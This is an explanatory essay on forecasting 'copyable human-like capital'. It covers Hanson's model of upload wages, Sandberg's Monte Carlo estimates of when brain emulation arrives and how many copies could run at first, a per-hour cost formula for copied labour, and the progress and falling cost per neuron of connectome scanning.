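# Early signs of cheap, copyable human-like capital: the trends to measure and how to monitor them

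## What copyable human-like capital means and why forecasters watch for it

Copyable human-like capital is software, alone or controlling a machine, that can do a skilled person's work and that its owner can duplicate without training each copy. It could come from a computer model of a particular brain, a general AI system, or the transfer of particular people's skills into software and robots. The supply of skilled labour has always grown slowly, because every new lawyer, surgeon or electrician needs years of training. If owners could duplicate a skill, the supply of that work could grow about as fast as factories could make the computers to run the copies. Forecasters track technical and economic measurements, hoping to see such a change early enough for people to prepare.

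### Why software copies and a skill does not

Economists call the knowledge, skills and health that make a person productive human capital. Becker's *The Age of Human Capital* cites studies that put it at over 70 percent of all capital in the United States. The figure is old but still a useful guide to the scale. In an entry for Econlib, an online economics library, Becker explained that this capital is called "human" because people cannot part with what they know the way they can part with a factory or a share certificate.

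Romer's *Endogenous Technological Change* (1990) made the contrast between human capital and software precise. A good is rival if one person's use of it keeps others from using it, and nonrival if any number of people can use it at once. The ability to add is rival because it resides in one body, which can be in only one place, and teaching a second person costs as much as teaching the first. A design or a computer program is nonrival because copying it costs almost nothing compared with creating it.

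Romer's example is a firm that spends 10,000 hours of engineering time designing a disk drive, then builds a $10 million factory and hires 100 workers to make 100,000 drives a year. To make 200,000 drives, the firm needs a second factory and another 100 workers, but it can reuse the design. If Y is output, A the nonrival inputs (such as the design) and X the rival ones (such as factories and workers), then Y(A, λX) = λY(A, X), so multiplying the rival inputs by λ multiplies output by λ with A unchanged. The workers' skill has always been part of X. Copyable human-like capital would move that skill into A, leaving in X only the computers, electricity and machine bodies that each working copy uses.

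People already pass skills to one another. Romer's later essay *Human Capital and Knowledge* describes human capital as neural connections in a single brain, which the owner can turn into text and a reader can turn back into skill by studying. Both steps take a lot of work. Researchers who built early expert systems, programs meant to hold everything a specialist knew, found the first step far harder than they had expected. Software that can act directly on the codified skill removes the second step, because nobody has to learn the skill again.

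### Hanson's contract lawyer

In a 1994 article in Extropy, a magazine about future technology, the economist Robin Hanson worked out what cheap copying would do to a labour market. The workers he considers are uploads, computer models of particular human brains. To make one, engineers would identify each small unit of a brain, its state and its connections, and run a good enough model of all the units together. They would not need to understand how the whole brain thinks. Hanson compares this to moving a program to a new type of computer without knowing how it works.

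His case begins with one upload, a contract lawyer, who is neutral about having more people like herself around. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her. The original would keep her job, her spouse and her possessions, and the copy would start from scratch. She might agree if she thinks the copy's life would be worth living, which depends on whether a contract lawyer's wages would cover some minimum standard of living. Where wages are well above that minimum, the copy can instead borrow the price of its computer and body and repay the loan out of its earnings.

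An upload stops making copies when the wage only just covers a copy's living costs and loan repayments. Suppose, for illustration, that contract lawyers earn $100,000 a year, and that a copy needs $30,000 a year to live acceptably and $40,000 to repay its loan. That leaves $30,000 to spare, so the upload accepts this offer and the next one. Each copy adds to the supply of contract lawyers and pushes the wage down, and she stops when it reaches $70,000. But if another equally able upload is content to live on $20,000, that upload keeps making copies until the wage reaches $60,000. Hanson concludes that the wage should quickly fall to near the lowest that any one such upload will work for. Many of the previous contract lawyers lose their jobs even though there are now more contract lawyers in total, and a large fraction of the profession consists of copies of one person.

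The argument rests on assumptions that Hanson mostly states himself:

- Nobody has built human-level AI by other means first, so human minds are still worth copying.
- Copying is fast, cheap and legal, and the law lets lenders collect from copies.
- Enough capable uploads are willing to copy themselves that they cannot conspire to keep wages high.
- The falling wage is a wage per unit of work produced and not per hour, so a copy on faster hardware could still earn more in an hour.

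He also expects several things to slow the adoption of uploads. Employers take time to absorb new workers, people learn most jobs by working beside others, and early uploads would be held back by not having ordinary bodies, so programmers would face competition before janitors did. He doesn't think the outcome has to be bad for everyone else. Total wealth should rise, and people who own shares in the firms that lend to uploads could gain more from those shares than they lose in wages.

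The first assumption now looks the weakest. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) finds that meaningful progress towards whole brain emulation has so far come only in small organisms such as worms and flies, so capable AI may well arrive by another route first. The wage mechanism would still operate, but with a lower floor, because an upload refuses to copy herself below an income she finds tolerable, whereas the owner of an AI system gains from running another copy whenever it earns more than it costs to run.

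Twenty years after Hanson's article, Sandberg (2014) listed "copyable human capital" among the likely consequences of emulation in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, a working paper that estimates when emulation might arrive. He saw reason to watch the trends even if emulation is improbable, because adapting to it may take decades of early effort across the world, and people who wait for the first working copy may have too little time. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) had already argued that even a low probability of such a large economic change merits investigation.

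Watching for signs only helps if they appear early. In its problem profile *Whole brain emulation*, the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours expects some warning of human emulation, because researchers will very likely emulate simple animals such as the roundworm *C. elegans* first. It considers emulation more predictable than other forms of AI for that reason.

### Three routes and what each one copies

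Sandberg's phrase referred to emulated people. The term copyable human-like capital also includes software that is not based on any one person's brain.

A whole brain emulation is a computer model that reproduces the internal causal dynamics of a particular brain and covers at least 90 percent of its neurons, the threshold that Zanichelli and colleagues adopt. If it worked for a human brain, the copy would have whatever the person knew, including things never written down. Sandberg and Bostrom formally distinguish emulation from simulation. One system simulates another if it starts from a matching state, receives the same inputs and produces the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the other if the rule that sets its next state from its current state and inputs is also the same, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states. A brain model would probably fail this strict test,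 because brains are likely to be chaotic and small differences at the start would grow until the outputs diverged. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that a softer standard may be possible, under which the model's errors need only be smaller than the noise already present in the brain.

Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the distinction between simulation and emulation with a language model that has learned from one person's diary. The model can imitate the author's style and opinions, but the diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the brain that wrote it. If someone asks about a childhood memory that the diary omits, the model will most likely make one up, whereas an emulation would recall the memory or report that it was missing. For an employer, the difference may not matter much in routine work such as drafting a contract, where the client is paying for the finished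 document. It matters in unfamiliar cases, where a simulation is more likely to fail.

Copying a trained AI means copying a file of parameters. Developers produce that file by adjusting a general model on a very large body of human output, and every duplicate has the same competences, which belong to no particular person. *Evolving the Productivity Equation* (2025) describes such digital labor as nonrival, because a developer can serve one user or a million with little extra cost, but excludable, because licences and access controls still allow the developer to charge. Its phrase "near-zero marginal cost" goes too far for work that needs long computation. Duplicating the file costs almost nothing, but each running copy ties up a processor, which has a price and can't be used for other work at the same time.

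Skill transfer reproduces a particular competence in software or a robot, using the records, demonstrations or outputs of someone or something that has it. *Incentives for Digital Twins* (2025) traces the method back to the "teach-and-repeat" machines that preceded computer-controlled machine tools, and gives an author's writing style and a surgeon's movements as modern cases. Skill transfer overlaps with trained AI, because general models also learn from people's recorded work, but it differs in aiming to reproduce how particular people do a particular job.

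The records for such a transfer are incomplete, and workers have some control over what is missing. Cullen, Li and Li (2025) found in *Labor as Capital* that workers hold back expertise once they know it can train AI. Their experiment, described in Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI*, had 971 participants from an online survey platform. Half watched a video explaining that AI systems can learn from records of workers' behaviour, including their own survey answers. In that group, 41 percent refused to hand over their past survey data for a $10 bonus, compared with 25 percent of those who saw a similar video without the explanation. Survey answers are a poor stand-in for a negotiator's judgement, so the size of the effect in a real workplace is uncertain.

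### Four properties and the cost of an hour

Whichever route it comes by, software counts as copyable human-like capital in the economic sense only if four properties hold together.

- **Competence:** it does the work to the standard of a skilled person, unfamiliar cases included.
- **Low running cost:** an hour of its work costs no more than the human work it replaces. Sandberg put the rough point of competition with human workers at a human-level simulation costing one million dollars.
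- **Cheap duplication:** the second copy costs a small fraction of what the first one did.
- **Acceptance by users:** customers, employers and regulators let it do the work and rely on the result.

A human expert has competence and acceptance but cannot be duplicated. An emulated lawyer that wrote good contracts but needed a national laboratory's supercomputer would fail on running cost. Failures of acceptance are harder to see from outside because the software may be working well. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models one cause, the limited time people have for checking. In its model, AI labour adds to effective capacity only to the extent that people can verify the output. Under that assumption, if people could check a tenth of what a million copies produced, those copies would supply as much usable work as 100,000 copies whose output was fully checked.

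A simple formula connects running cost with duplication. The cost of one hour of work by one copy is

F/H + r

where F is the one-off cost of creating the first working version, H is the total number of hours that all the copies work, and r is the running cost per hour. Take an illustrative F of $1 billion, and let each copy work 2,000 hours, roughly a human working year.

| Copies at work | Total hours (H) | One-off cost per hour (F/H) |
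|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | $500,000 |
| 1,000 | 2 million | $500 |
| 100,000 | 200 million | $5 |
| 1,000,000 | 2 billion | $0.50 |

If r is $10, an hour from the single copy costs $500,010 and an hour from any of the million costs $10.50. If skilled human work costs w an hour, the copies become cheaper once H exceeds F/(w − r). With w at $50 and r at $10, that takes 25 million hours, or one year's work by 12,500 copies. If r is above w, the copies never become cheaper, however many there are. Once a system is in wide use, r makes up nearly all of the cost, so a forecaster can learn more from the price of running the software than from its development budget. Rare skills are an exception. If a transfer costs $10 million and the world needs only 100,000 hours of the skill, the transfer adds $100 to the cost of every hour.

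Treating F as a one-off cost makes the copies look somewhat cheaper than they are. *No Last Mile* (2026) models codified skill as knowledge that firms can reuse at scale but that goes out of date, so they keep paying people to renew it. In that case, H should include only the hours worked before the skill needs renewing. With a million copies of the billion-dollar system, F/H would be about 17 cents if the skill stayed current for three years, but $2 if it lasted three months. The formula also leaves out interest on the initial spending, and it measures the cost of the labour rather than the price buyers pay. A firm that charged only r would never recover F. Hanson suggests that sellers of upload labour might charge well above the cost of an extra copy to recoup a large initial training cost, much as software companies do.

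### Leading, coincident and lagging indicators

Indicators of copyable human-like capital can be sorted by timing, as economists sort the statistics they use to follow recessions. The *Business Cycle Indicators Handbook*, published by the Conference Board, a business research organisation, describes leading indicators as series that tend to turn before the economy does, such as new orders and housing permits. Coincident indicators, such as employment and production, measure the current state of the economy, and lagging indicators, such as the average duration of unemployment, turn afterwards. For copyable human-like capital, a leading indicator might be the cost of mapping a neuron or the length of task that an AI system can complete. The amount of paid skilled work that copies already do would be a coincident indicator, and wages in the affected occupations would probably lag. The Conference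 Board recommends reading leading series alongside the other two kinds, partly because lagging series can reveal imbalances that the leading ones miss. Recession forecasters can test each series against many past recessions, but copyable human-like capital has no earlier arrival to test against, so the case for calling any of its indicators "leading" has to rest on how the technology works.

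## How much warning each missing component would give

Whole brain emulation needs several technologies, and how much warning people get depends on which one comes last. Sandberg explored this in a 2014 working paper with a Monte Carlo model, which draws each uncertain quantity at random, calculates the result, and repeats this many times to get a spread of outcomes.

### How the model works

Sandberg assumes that the first human emulation needs four things: enough computing power to run a brain model at the right level of detail, a project that can afford that computing power, a way to scan one whole human brain at that level, and enough neuroscience to turn the scan into a working model.

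1. Draw a level of detail. The scale has eleven levels and runs from broad functional modules down to quantum interactions. The draws centre on the detailed side of level 5, electrophysiology, which represents the voltages and ion channels in small compartments of each neuron, and they spread by about one level. The level determines C, the computing power that the emulation needs.
2. Draw a budget B for the computing, between $1 million and $1 billion, with every factor of ten equally likely.
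3. Draw a computing trend M(t), the power that a dollar buys in year t. The program resamples historical data that Koh and Magee published in 2006 and fits an S-shaped curve, which climbs steeply and then levels off. The hardware date is the first year in which M(t) × B reaches C.
4. Draw a scanning date. Serious work on brain-scale scanning begins at some point in the 30 years after the paper. The time it then takes comes from a normal distribution with a mean of 10 years and a standard deviation of 10, and the program makes any negative draw positive.
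5. Draw a neuroscience date, counted from the same starting point but with a much wider standard deviation of 30 years.
6. Take the latest of the hardware, scanning and neuroscience dates as the year of the first emulation.

Suppose one run draws a $100 million budget and a trend under which that sum first buys enough computing in 2058. Research starts in 2025. Scanning takes 12 years, so the scanner is ready in 2037, and neuroscience takes 25, so it is ready in 2050. Hardware is the last necessary technology to arrive, which makes it the limiting component, and the emulation arrives in 2058. If neuroscience had taken 45 years, the emulation would have arrived in 2070.

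Taking the latest of the components' dates gives a later result than any one component suggests. If three independent technologies each had a 50% chance of being ready by 2050, the chance that all three were ready by then would be one in eight. The dates in Sandberg's model are partly linked, because scanning and neuroscience share a starting point.

Some of the distributions are better supported than others. The one for level of detail comes from an informal poll at the 2007 workshop that led to Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap. Most participants favoured levels 4 to 6, while two thought a coarser model might do and two thought early emulations might need level 8 or 9. In the roadmap's figures, moving one level up or down from electrophysiology shifts the hardware date by 11 to 26 years. For scanning, Sandberg used the human genome project as a rough guide. He had no such guide for neuroscience,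 because he expects nobody to know which past projects it resembles until it is too late for the comparison to help.

### What the model found

Sandberg ran 100,000 scenarios. In those where emulation arrives, the median date is 2064, half of the dates fall between 2053 and 2080, and only 2.4 percent come before 2040. Hardware is the last component to arrive in 56 percent of these scenarios, neuroscience in 35 percent and scanning in 8 percent. He also tried older computing data from a 2001 paper by the economist William Nordhaus, and an exponential curve that never levels off.

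| Computing trend | Median date | Middle half of dates | Runs in which computing never suffices | Most common limiting component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koh and Magee data, S-shaped curve | 2064 | 2053–2080 | 20% | Hardware (56%) |
| Nordhaus data, S-shaped curve | 2059 | 2047–2074 | 51% | Neuroscience (51%) |
| Exponential curve | 2115 | 2101–2129 | None, given enough time | Hardware (most runs) |

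The medians leave out runs in which emulation never arrives. Counting those runs, the chance of emulation by the main version's median date of 2064 is 40 percent, not 50. The Nordhaus version has a median five years earlier, but emulation never arrives in just over half of its runs, so the chance by 2059 is only about 25 percent. These failures probably also help explain why neuroscience is so often the last component to be ready in that version, because runs that need a great deal of computing tend to drop out, and in the remaining runs the hardware is ready early.

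The exponential curve puts no ceiling on computing, but it still delays the median date by half a century because a single exponential fitted to the whole history rises more slowly than the recent data. Sandberg writes that the alternative data and curves do not change his conclusions drastically. That is fair for his general point that the probability of emulation could go from negligible to politically important within a few decades, but not for his estimate of when emulation will arrive.

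Hanson criticized the ceiling in an earlier version of the model in his blog post *Computing cost floor soon*. In some runs, the cost of computing permanently stops falling while it is still too high for an emulation. Living cells would then always be the cheaper way to run a mind, which Hanson finds very implausible. He also objects that the money available to a project never grows, as if economic growth had stopped. Both objections seem right, and accepting them makes it more likely that emulation arrives eventually. They have less bearing on when it would arrive, since the exponential version has no ceiling and gives the latest dates.

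Some later papers credit the 2064 date to the 2008 roadmap. The roadmap says only that human emulation should be possible before mid-century if electrophysiological models are detailed enough. *Everything and More*, an article on emulation in the *Journal of Philosophy*, correctly credits the date to the working paper but reports a 50 percent chance of emulation by 2064 without mentioning that Sandberg's estimate assumes emulation will eventually arrive.

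### Why the last component determines the warning

If hardware is the last missing component, researchers will already be able to scan brains and turn the scans into working models, and will need only cheaper computers. They could emulate small brains first because those need less computing. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a mouse has about 0.1 percent as many synapses as a human. If computing needs rise in proportion to synapses, a mouse emulation would become affordable 11 to 19 years before a human one, depending on how fast computing gets cheaper. A macaque has 14 percent as many synapses as a human, so a macaque emulation would become affordable only three to five years before a human one.

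The warning of 11 to 19 years assumes that the budget stays the same, but a successful mouse emulation could attract more money. A human emulation needs a thousand times as much hardware as a mouse emulation, so once $1 million buys enough hardware for a mouse, $1 billion buys enough for a human. If someone is willing to spend that much and has a scanned human brain to run, the mouse emulation won't give 11 to 19 years of warning. Forecasters should therefore record both the animal emulated and the cost of running the emulation.

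If scanning comes last, the warning should still be fairly good, because observers can compare how much tissue the machines scan in a year with the size of a human brain. Spending more on machines can shorten the wait here too. Sandberg adds that a few scanned brains might then serve as templates for many emulations, as in Hanson's example of the contract lawyer.

If neuroscience comes last, there may be almost no warning. Computers would already be fast enough and complete scans would exist, but models built from those scans would not behave like brains until somebody worked out what was missing. Sandberg points out that this could happen after a long period in which most people think the field has made no progress and isn't worth monitoring. Emulations of small animals might still come first, but they would be less useful for forecasting. If the missing knowledge applies to all nervous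 systems, a working insect emulation might precede a human one by only the time it takes to repeat the procedure. If it is specific to mammals, insect emulations could work for decades without showing how far away a human one was. 80,000 Hours's expectation that simple animals will provide some warning is therefore safest if hardware comes last.

Bostrom had made the same point about order in his book *Superintelligence*, according to the notes for *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, an online discussion of the book. One contributor to that discussion argued that emulation is unusual because the technology could jump abruptly. Researchers would be copying a design they had not worked out themselves, and their progress might bring no visible benefit until they succeeded, just as better lock-picking brings none until the lock opens. Another replied that there is a continuum between copying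 a brain in detail and learning useful principles from it. On that view, better understanding would reduce the computing power emulations need, and observers could see this progress before a full emulation worked.

The likelihood of the low-warning case, in which neuroscience comes last, varies between versions of the model. Among successful runs, neuroscience is last in about a third with the Koh and Magee data, in half with the Nordhaus data, and seldom with the exponential curve. If computing keeps getting cheaper quickly, there will therefore probably be less warning.

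### Overshoot

The order of arrival also affects how many copies can run at the start. Overshoot is the number of human-level copies that a fixed budget can run on the day the first one works. Sandberg sets the budget at $1 million, his rough point of competition with human workers. Overshoot depends on how long the hardware has been ready. If it has been ready for D years, and computing becomes ten times cheaper every d years, then

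overshoot = ($1 million / B) × 10^(D/d)

When hardware is last, D is zero, so overshoot lies between 0.001, for a billion-dollar project, and 1, for a million-dollar project. The first emulation is too expensive for wide use, and more copies follow only as computers get cheaper. In the earlier example, where neuroscience came 12 years after the hardware, a tenfold fall in cost every four years would let $1 million run 10 copies on the first day. If neuroscience came 30 years after the hardware, the same sum would run more than 300,000. With a tenfold fall every 6.4 years, the slowest rate in the 2008 roadmap, the 12-year wait would give less than one copy. An owner could also run fewer copies faster, though how well a brain's work divides among processors would limit their speed.

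Sandberg's results are densest at overshoots below 1,000, but the upper quarter reaches several billion copies and the upper tenth reaches 10^16, more than a million for every person alive. He doubts how plausible these extreme cases are, with good reason. They combine an unexpectedly simple brain with a very late breakthrough, and they depend on computing trends that diverge enormously over time. By 2100, the 90 percent range for what a dollar buys runs from 1.3 × 10^9 to 3.0 × 10^46 million instructions per second. Sandberg cites a theoretical limit of about 10^50 bits per second for each kilogram of matter. Even at one bit per instruction, a dollar would have to buy 300 kilograms of matter computing at that limit to reach the top of his range. The model also ignores energy costs, although most of its emulations use far more power than a living brain and some need more than the world's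 current electricity production. Overshoots in the tens or thousands are much easier to defend and would be enough to disturb a labour market.

Sandberg had worked on the same idea for AI in *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010). The paper examines a common argument that human-level AI will arrive before 2060 because cheap processors will soon exceed the brain's power and the software will follow within two decades. Sandberg's blog post *Why early singularities are softer* (2010) explains why the software might take longer. Some discoveries have to come one after another, so 10,000 people working for one year probably can't match 1,000 people working for ten. Computing capacity had grown about a billionfold since 1970, and the number of people in computer science about twentyfold, without an equally large gain in machine intelligence.

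The pair then compare hardware and software as obstacles. If hardware is the obstacle, the first human-level AI will use nearly all the computing its developers can afford, and they will need more machines to run more copies. If software is the obstacle, hardware will keep improving while researchers look for the right ideas. Once they find them, there will be a "hardware overhang" on which many copies can run at once. Sandberg concludes that it is hard to argue coherently that human-level AI will arrive both late and gradually, and notes that the overhang applies to brain emulations too.

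The evidence that software was the main obstacle for AI has weakened since 2010. Scaling laws describe how AI systems improve regularly with more computing. The RAND study *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) treats them as a real source of predictive information, which would put trained AI closer to the gradual case. But training a large AI system takes far more computing than running one copy of it, so a developer that uses all its hardware for training can run many copies on that hardware when the training ends.

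### What newer evidence would change

Running more scenarios would not make Sandberg's dates more reliable. He calls the model little more than a combination of his own guesses and says readers should take its predictions "with a great deal of salt". The model is mainly useful for showing how the result changes when someone else's guesses replace his. Sarma and colleagues recommend this kind of testing for models that influence expectations about AI, and recommend that independent teams replicate the models and check which assumptions affect the results most.

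The list of components may be too short. *Will We Hit a Wall?* (Alstott, 2014) warns that most forecasts of emulation consider only some of the technologies it needs, so a slow one could be missing. In a model that takes the latest date among the components, adding a necessary component can delay the result but not bring it forward. Recording activity in living brains may be one such component. Zanichelli and colleagues treat it as a separate stage before scanning, and find that without such recordings, a brain's structure leaves many of a model's parameters undetermined.

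The starting date for research also needs revising. Sandberg meant the point when scanning changes from small exploratory projects to an industrial effort aimed at whole brains. Zanichelli and colleagues count fewer than 500 people working on brain emulation worldwide, which suggests that this change hasn't happened yet. If every year from 2014 to 2044 was equally likely at first, and the change hasn't happened by 2026, the average starting date moves from 2029 to 2035. The scanning and neuroscience dates then move six years later too.

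The model assumes that a scan becomes possible after some years of work, whatever it costs. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo that draws heavily on the work of Zanichelli and colleagues, estimates that one human scan would cost around $4 billion even with an optimised set-up. Because this is a one-off cost, it would delay the first emulation without making later copies of the same brain much more expensive. The memo also estimates that each running copy would need at least 10,000 high-end AI processors, far more than $1 million can buy. Overshoot would therefore be well below one even if the scan and the neuroscience were ready today.

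Neuroscience probably needs two forecast dates, one for emulations that can't learn and one for those that can. The memo separates the rules by which neurons pass signals over milliseconds and seconds, which it describes as tractable, from the rules by which their connections change over hours and days, which it calls the critical uncertainty. A model with only the first set might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it would be frozen, meaning unable to learn. Schons, who co-wrote the 2025 report on brain emulation, has suggested the late 2040s for a first human emulation on optimistic assumptions, with a possible error of 20 to 50 years. According to the memo, he probably means a frozen emulation. A frozen emulation couldn't do a job that requires learning, so its arrival might give useful warning of the more capable kind.

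The largest omission is help from AI. Participants in the expert forecasting survey *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) thought that human emulation, if it came at all, would probably come in the distant future or after general AI, and that AI could speed it up. According to the memo, advanced AI would probably remove most of the work of tracing neurons in images and improve the design of experiments, but help much less with the physical steps. By the memo's estimate, emulation would take at least about another year even if human-level general AI arrived tomorrow, because researchers would still have to grow neurons for experiments, test the method on a mouse, and slice and scan a human brain.

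In Sandberg's model, AI of that kind would speed up work on several components at once. The remaining scanning and neuroscience work could finish within a few years of the AI's arrival, even if both had moved slowly before. Past progress in brain science would then be a poor guide to when emulation will arrive, and progress in AI would give earlier warning.

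## Brain scanning: resolution, volume and cost per neuron

Scanning is the easiest component of Sandberg's model to track, because researchers publish how much tissue they have imaged and how many neurons they have traced. A scan produces a connectome, a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them. The map lacks much of the information needed to predict how those neurons behave. Researchers have complete connectomes for worms and fruit flies, but for mice and humans they have mapped only pieces of brain tissue of about a cubic millimetre.

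### From tissue to wiring diagram

The thinnest axons, the fibres that carry a neuron's output, are about 50 nanometres wide. Researchers want voxels (three-dimensional pixels) 10 to 20 nanometres across to follow these axons and see synapses properly, according to Zanichelli and colleagues.

The first step is fixation, in which researchers pump chemicals through the animal's brain while killing it, to hold the brain's structure in place. They then take the brain out, stain it, and, if it is large, cut it into slabs about 1 mm thick. Larger brains are harder to cut cleanly.

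For electron microscopy, researchers then either cut the slab into sections 30 to 100 nanometres thick, or repeatedly image the exposed face of a block and shave off a thin layer. The team that mapped the male fruit fly's nervous system used the second method. It cut the tissue into 66 pieces and ran seven electron microscopes for a year, according to Innovate UK's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience*.

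Software then aligns the images and traces each neuron from one image to the next. At a spacing of 20 nanometres, an axon 1 mm long runs through 50,000 images, so even a rare mistake can ruin the tracing. A split error breaks one neuron into pieces, and a merge error joins two neurons together. Gerry Rubin, a senior author of the male fly study, says in International Business Times' *Scientists Complete Second Full Map Of Fruit Fly Brain* that the proofreaders sometimes asked for "less greedy" software, because separating wrongly joined neurons is harder than joining fragments.

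Proofreading, in which people correct these errors, is the slowest step. MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* says that proofreading the male fly took the equivalent of 44 years of work. At 2,000 hours a year, that is about half an hour per neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues report an estimate of 40 hours to proofread the nearby axon branches of a single pyramidal neuron in mouse cortex, one of the hardest types to trace.

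### Electrons, swollen tissue and X-rays

Nearly all existing connectomes come from electron microscopes. The fastest microscopes scan with 91 beams at once and, allowing for downtime, image 100 to 200 million voxels a second. Twenty of them running at the higher rate would need about four years to image a mouse brain of 500 cubic millimetres at a resolution of 10 nanometres. An advanced instrument costs between $0.5 million and $10 million, and only a handful of facilities have several. The images also show little about which molecules are present.

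Expansion microscopy enlarges tissue so that researchers can resolve finer detail with a light microscope. Ordinary light microscopes can't separate features closer than about 250 nanometres. Researchers embed the tissue in a gel that swells in water and stretches it evenly in every direction, so a 16-fold expansion lowers the limit to about 16 nanometres in the original tissue. They can also identify the type of synapse by attaching antibodies that mark particular proteins.

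Tavakoli and colleagues demonstrated this in 2025 with a method called LICONN. They used a standard light microscope to image about a thousandth of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex in 6.5 hours, finely enough to trace all the neurons in it. At that speed, one microscope would take about 370 years to image a whole mouse brain, compared with about 80 years for one 91-beam electron microscope. The light microscope is much cheaper, and faster optics could narrow the gap in speed.

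X-rays pass through tissue several millimetres thick, so researchers need far fewer cuts and can usually image the same sample again with other methods. In 2023 Bosch and colleagues resolved individual synapses this way, at a resolution better than 40 nanometres. But the method generally needs intense X-rays from a particle accelerator called a synchrotron, and scientists already compete for time on these machines. Nobody has yet used X-rays to image a large volume at synaptic resolution.

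An announcement of a whole-brain scan therefore means little without the resolution. The ExA-SPIM light microscope has imaged entire mouse brains in 24 hours per colour channel, but its resolution of about 250 by 250 by 750 nanometres is far too coarse to trace every neuron. SYNAPSE, a collaboration of synchrotron facilities, plans to image a whole human brain at 300 nanometres. If it succeeds, it will map cells and long-distance pathways but not synapses.

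Storage is expensive but probably won't determine when a whole human brain is first scanned. At 10 nanometres and two bytes per voxel, a scan of a mouse brain fills about one exabyte, or a million terabytes. A human brain fills 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, between an eighth and a sixth of the world's estimated digital storage capacity in 2025. Li and colleagues have compressed electron microscope images by up to 128 times without making neurons harder to reconstruct. If that worked on whole brains, a mouse brain would need about 8 petabytes and a human brain 16 to 22 exabytes. Large commercial data centres can each hold several exabytes.

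### Barcodes and PATHFINDER

Proofreading accounts for more than 95 percent of the cost of mapping mouse tissue with electron microscopes, so the most valuable advances reduce the need for human correction.

Protein barcodes let software recognise a neuron again after losing track of it. In PRISM, a method from the nonprofit research organisation E11 Bio, viruses deliver the genes for 18 proteins into mouse neurons. Each neuron makes its own combination of the proteins, and antibodies reveal the combination over several rounds of staining. Software can then match two fragments of the same neuron across a gap of hundreds of micrometres. In about a hundredth of a cubic millimetre of mouse hippocampus, automatic tracing was eight times as accurate with PRISM as with single-colour labelling.

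Eighteen proteins, each present or absent, allow about 262,000 combinations, or barcodes. A mouse has 70 million neurons, so even if the barcodes were spread evenly, about 270 neurons would share each one, and the software would still have to tell them apart by position. Getting the barcodes into every neuron is harder. One of the better viruses for delivery through the bloodstream reaches only 5 to 20 percent of brain cells.

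Google Research's PATHFINDER, which Januszewski and colleagues described in a 2025 preprint, needs no barcodes. It generates many possible ways of joining the traced fragments. A second model, which sees a larger region at once, then checks whether each assembled shape is plausible for a neuron. The developers report an 84-fold increase in proofreading throughput on high-quality images from one type of electron microscopy. The gain could be smaller on damaged tissue or on images made another way.

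### The largest maps so far

| Tissue | Neurons | Share of the brain | Proofreading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*), whole nervous system | About 300 | All | Complete, in about ten datasets |
| Female fruit fly, brain | 139,255 | All | Complete |
| Male fruit fly, brain and nerve cord | 166,691 | All | Complete |
| Larval zebrafish, brain | Reconstruction unfinished | All imaged | Under way in 2025 |
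| Mouse, 1 mm³ of visual cortex | About 120,000 | 0.2% | About 1,700 axons by January 2025 |
| Human, 1 mm³ of temporal cortex | About 16,000 cells | 0.00007% | 104 cells in the first release |

The female fly count comes from FlyWire, the consortium that proofread the map and published it in *Nature* in October 2024. Berg, Beckett and colleagues published the male map in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome* (*Cell*, September 2026). The male count of 166,691 comes from the abstract of their 2025 preprint, *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome*, and the institutions behind the study now round it to 166,700.

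Published synapse counts for the male fly agree less well. Innovate UK gives 124 million connections and Google Research's *A connectomics milestone mapping the complete male fruit fly brain* gives 125 million, while International Business Times reports more than 300 million, along with only about 150,000 neurons. The Innovate UK and Google figures are safer because both organisations are close to the project. Researchers can also adjust the sensitivity of their synapse-detecting software, so synapse totals are a poor basis for comparing maps.

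Neuroscience News' *Complete Drosophila Nervous System Mapped* reports that a team led from Harvard and Princeton has also published a map of an adult fly's central nervous system. Several fly maps are now finished, so another would be weak evidence of progress towards mammals. Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system* reports that the male fly team's next targets are larval zebrafish and adult *Danionella*, a tiny fish.

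Judging by neuron counts alone makes the mouse and human samples look much more complete than they are. Software has traced most of their cells, but people have checked the tracing for under 2 percent of the neurons in the mouse sample and under 1 percent of the cells in the human sample.

### What the cost series implies

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the full cost of one quality-controlled neuron, from sample preparation to proofreading, fell from about $16,500 for the 1986 worm map to roughly $100 in recent larval zebrafish projects, in 2025 dollars. A companion summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), projects about $1 per neuron by 2030 and gives whole-brain mapping budgets of $1 billion for a mouse and $100 billion for a human.

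The fall from $16,500 to $100 is a factor of 165, or about 7.4 halvings in 39 years. That is one halving every 5.3 years. If the trend continued from $100 in 2025, the cost in year t would be

$100 × 2^(−(t − 2025)/5.3)

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, so mapping all of them for $100 billion means spending $1.16 per neuron. The trend reaches that cost around 2059.

| Map and budget | Cost per neuron | Year on the 1986–2025 trend |
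|---|---|---|
| Mouse, $1 billion | $14.29 | 2040 |
| Mouse, $100 million | $1.43 | 2057 |
| Human, $100 billion | $1.16 | 2059 |
| Human, $4 billion | $0.05 | 2084 |

The last row uses the estimate of $4 billion for an optimised human scan from the 2026 memo discussed earlier, assuming that the $4 billion has to cover the whole reconstruction.

To reach the projected $1 by 2030, the cost would have to halve every nine months, seven times as fast as before. If the old trend continued, it would be about $52 in 2030. A fall that fast is possible if software takes over most of the proofreading, but the historical series provides no evidence for it.

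The series is a weak basis for either date. It rests on three mapping efforts in three species, and Zanichelli and colleagues write that a precise historical trendline isn't currently feasible because projects differ in computing, image quality and reconstruction goals.

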